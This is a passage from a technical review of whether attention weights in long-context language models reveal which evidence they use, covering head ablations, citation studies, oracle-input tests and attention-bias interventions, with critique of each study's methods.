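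This experiment also tests attention causally. Replacing a head's query changes where the head attends but leaves its value and output matrices alone, so the collapse shows that retrieval depends on where these heads attend. The models could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, so the damage was fairly specific. On MuSiQue, where questions require combining several paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. But the result varied between models. Switching off the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of model and long-document task.

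The formula counts only a head's direct effect on the answer's score and ignores what later layers do with its output. When the researchers measured each head's effect separately in Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten most influential heads were among LOCOS's top ten. The LOCOS heads matter as a group, but a high LOCOS score does not show that a particular head is necessary.

### Right passage, wrong answer

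A model can attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (*MMLONGCITE*, 2025) studied models that answer questions about long series of images and cite the images they used. For two models, they ranked the images by the attention they received from the response and checked whether the supporting images were in the top ten. They concluded that for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, high attention was "necessary but insufficient" for a correct answer. When this model attended to the evidence but cited it poorly, its answers scored only 38.89 out of 100. The 3-billion-parameter version did badly even when it attended to the right images and cited them.

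The attention analysis used only 40 questions, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. Each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 38.89% requires a multiple of nine questions and may come from just nine. The top-ten cutoff is also generous, because in a document with 16 page images, ten chosen at random would include any given page 63% of the time. The claim of insufficiency therefore seems safe, but showing necessity would require a larger sample.

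Zhou and colleagues also sorted 120 failures per model by hand. The 7-billion-parameter model cited at least one correct image but still gave a wrong answer in 48% of its failures, compared with 78% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model made fewer citation errors, so misreading the right image accounted for a larger share of its failures. Citations are part of the model's output and don't measure attention, but these failures resemble the trial classifier's error of finding the right sentence and misreading "greater reductions".

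In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) ran an oracle test on language models without measuring attention. Each model answered the same questions with four different inputs. The table gives the range of F1 scores for three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

| Input | Synthetic documents | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.00–0.01 | 0.24–0.30 |
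| Full text | 0.51–0.54 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Passages from a search tool | 0.85–0.99 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Supporting passages only | 0.90–1.00 | 0.77–0.80 |

On the synthetic documents, the models did only a little over half as well with the full text as with the supporting passages, even though the full text contained everything they needed. On HotpotQA, they did almost as well with the full text as with the supporting passages, and better than with the search tool's selection, which could leave out a document that the question required.

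The synthetic results may reflect truncated input. In a larger run that varied the length of the text, the three models recovered 54% to 62% of the oracle's advantage at 8,000 tokens, 30% to 31% at 16,000 and 15% to 16% at 32,000. These shares are nearly the same across models and roughly halve each time the length doubles. If the software had passed only about the last 5,000 tokens to the models, the evidence would have survived in about 61%, 31% and 15% of the texts. At 32,000 tokens, the models also did best when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, which fits this explanation. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so truncation is only a conjecture. But until someone rules it out, these scores only weakly support the conclusion that the models had the evidence and failed to use it.

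### Interventions on attention

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, changed attention directly in a task much like Liu's. They hid three contradictory sentences in a long text, which gave the password to an invented place as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model preferred the first sentence it met. The researchers then added a bias to the attention scores of the second sentence's tokens:

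$$L_{ij} \leftarrow L_{ij} + \alpha_j$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax for position $i$ attending to token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is now the bias. A bias of 1 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. As the bias grew, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the model's answer switched. This is only one example, but it supports interpreting Liu's correlation as causal, because shifting attention between rival statements was enough to change the answer.

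Zhang and colleagues turned this into an attribution method. They give every input token its own bias, shared by all heads and layers, and search for the smallest set of biases that makes a chosen output token more likely. Tokens that need a large bias count as important. In their tests, the method put 10% to 30% more of its total score on the relevant text than existing methods. However, the scores come from an intervention, not from the model's ordinary attention weights. The search could also find a way to produce "Yin" that the model did not use, just as Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries reached the same predictions with different attention weights.

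The same paper reports that existing attribution methods, including gradients and rollout, put more than half of their score on irrelevant text even in short prompts, and did barely better than chance in some prompts longer than 2,000 tokens. Part of this decline would occur even if the methods ranked every relevant token above every irrelevant one, because the relevant tokens' share of the total score shrinks as the text grows, as their share of attention does.

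In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) let the model select which text to hide. They divided long inputs into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. While writing its answer, the model can name the segments it needs, and the software hides the others until the model requests the full text again. For example, to work out how long after its founding a company went public, the model might open one segment for the founding year and another for the listing year, then subtract with no segment visible.

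| Measure | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in attended tokens | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy with ordinary prompts | 86.5% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy with the new prompt, nothing hidden | 87.0% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy with the new prompt, other segments hidden | 85.1% | 82.8% |

The first row counts every earlier token the model could read at each step, whatever its attention weight. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on Gemma and 2.1 on Qwen compared with ordinary prompts. Hiding text outside the segments the model named therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, so those segments contained most of the information it still needed.

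This test is weaker than one in which the model receives only the chosen segments. The model could see the full text during part of each answer, so about half of the earlier tokens stayed visible overall, and it could have found the answer during that time. It had also processed the whole input before any tokens were hidden, so the states of the visible tokens could carry information from hidden ones. Ho and colleagues chose the 15 tasks for the main comparison and report six others on which the method lost accuracy or used more attention.

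Hiding text from a model can lower its accuracy even when the text contains no evidence. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of neutral padding from Qwen2.5-1.5B but kept the position numbering, accuracy fell by 46 points, although the same padding did not lower accuracy when visible. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps in the numbering, which did not occur in training. Some of the small loss in Ho's experiment may have the same cause. As with deleting words from a classifier's input, a drop in accuracy after masking does not prove that the model was using the hidden text as evidence.

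### Why attention predicts more here than in the classifiers

Liu's results and those from the trial reports follow a similar pattern. Across the 20 variants of the trial classifier, mass accounted for 34% of the variation in F1, but for only 5% without the three variants that had almost no attention left on the evidence. Liu's figures drop in a similar way without the inputs that contain a rival. The trial figures come from comparing classifiers and Liu's from comparing single inputs, but in both, most of the predictive power comes from cases where the evidence has lost much of its attention.

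The link between attention and evidence use is easier to see in language models because researchers can choose which heads to examine. Liu's eight heads and the 50 that LOCOS selects are a small part of a model. The other heads serve different functions, so including them would add variation unrelated to the evidence. The older classifiers have only a single set of attention weights, so researchers can't select among heads.

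Trial reports also differ from planted-code tests in that they can repeat the evidence. A planted four-digit code appears only once, and no other sentence helps a model guess it, so attention that moves away from the code goes to useless or wrong text. In a trial report, attention may move from the marked sentence to an unmarked one that gives the same result. The marked sentence then receives less attention, even though the model still gets the useful information.

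Finally, the answer to Liu's question is a string of tokens in the fact itself. A head that copies what it attends to raises the score of the right number roughly in proportion to the attention weight it gives that number. This is the special case in which attention mass determines the score. NoLiMa requires more than copying, and the best choice of heads for it usually depended on what they wrote as well as where they attended. For the trial reports, the model must also turn "greater reductions" into "decreased" and keep track of which treatment did better. Even perfect attention to the right sentence would not prevent the errors that Li's language model made when the two treatments were swapped.
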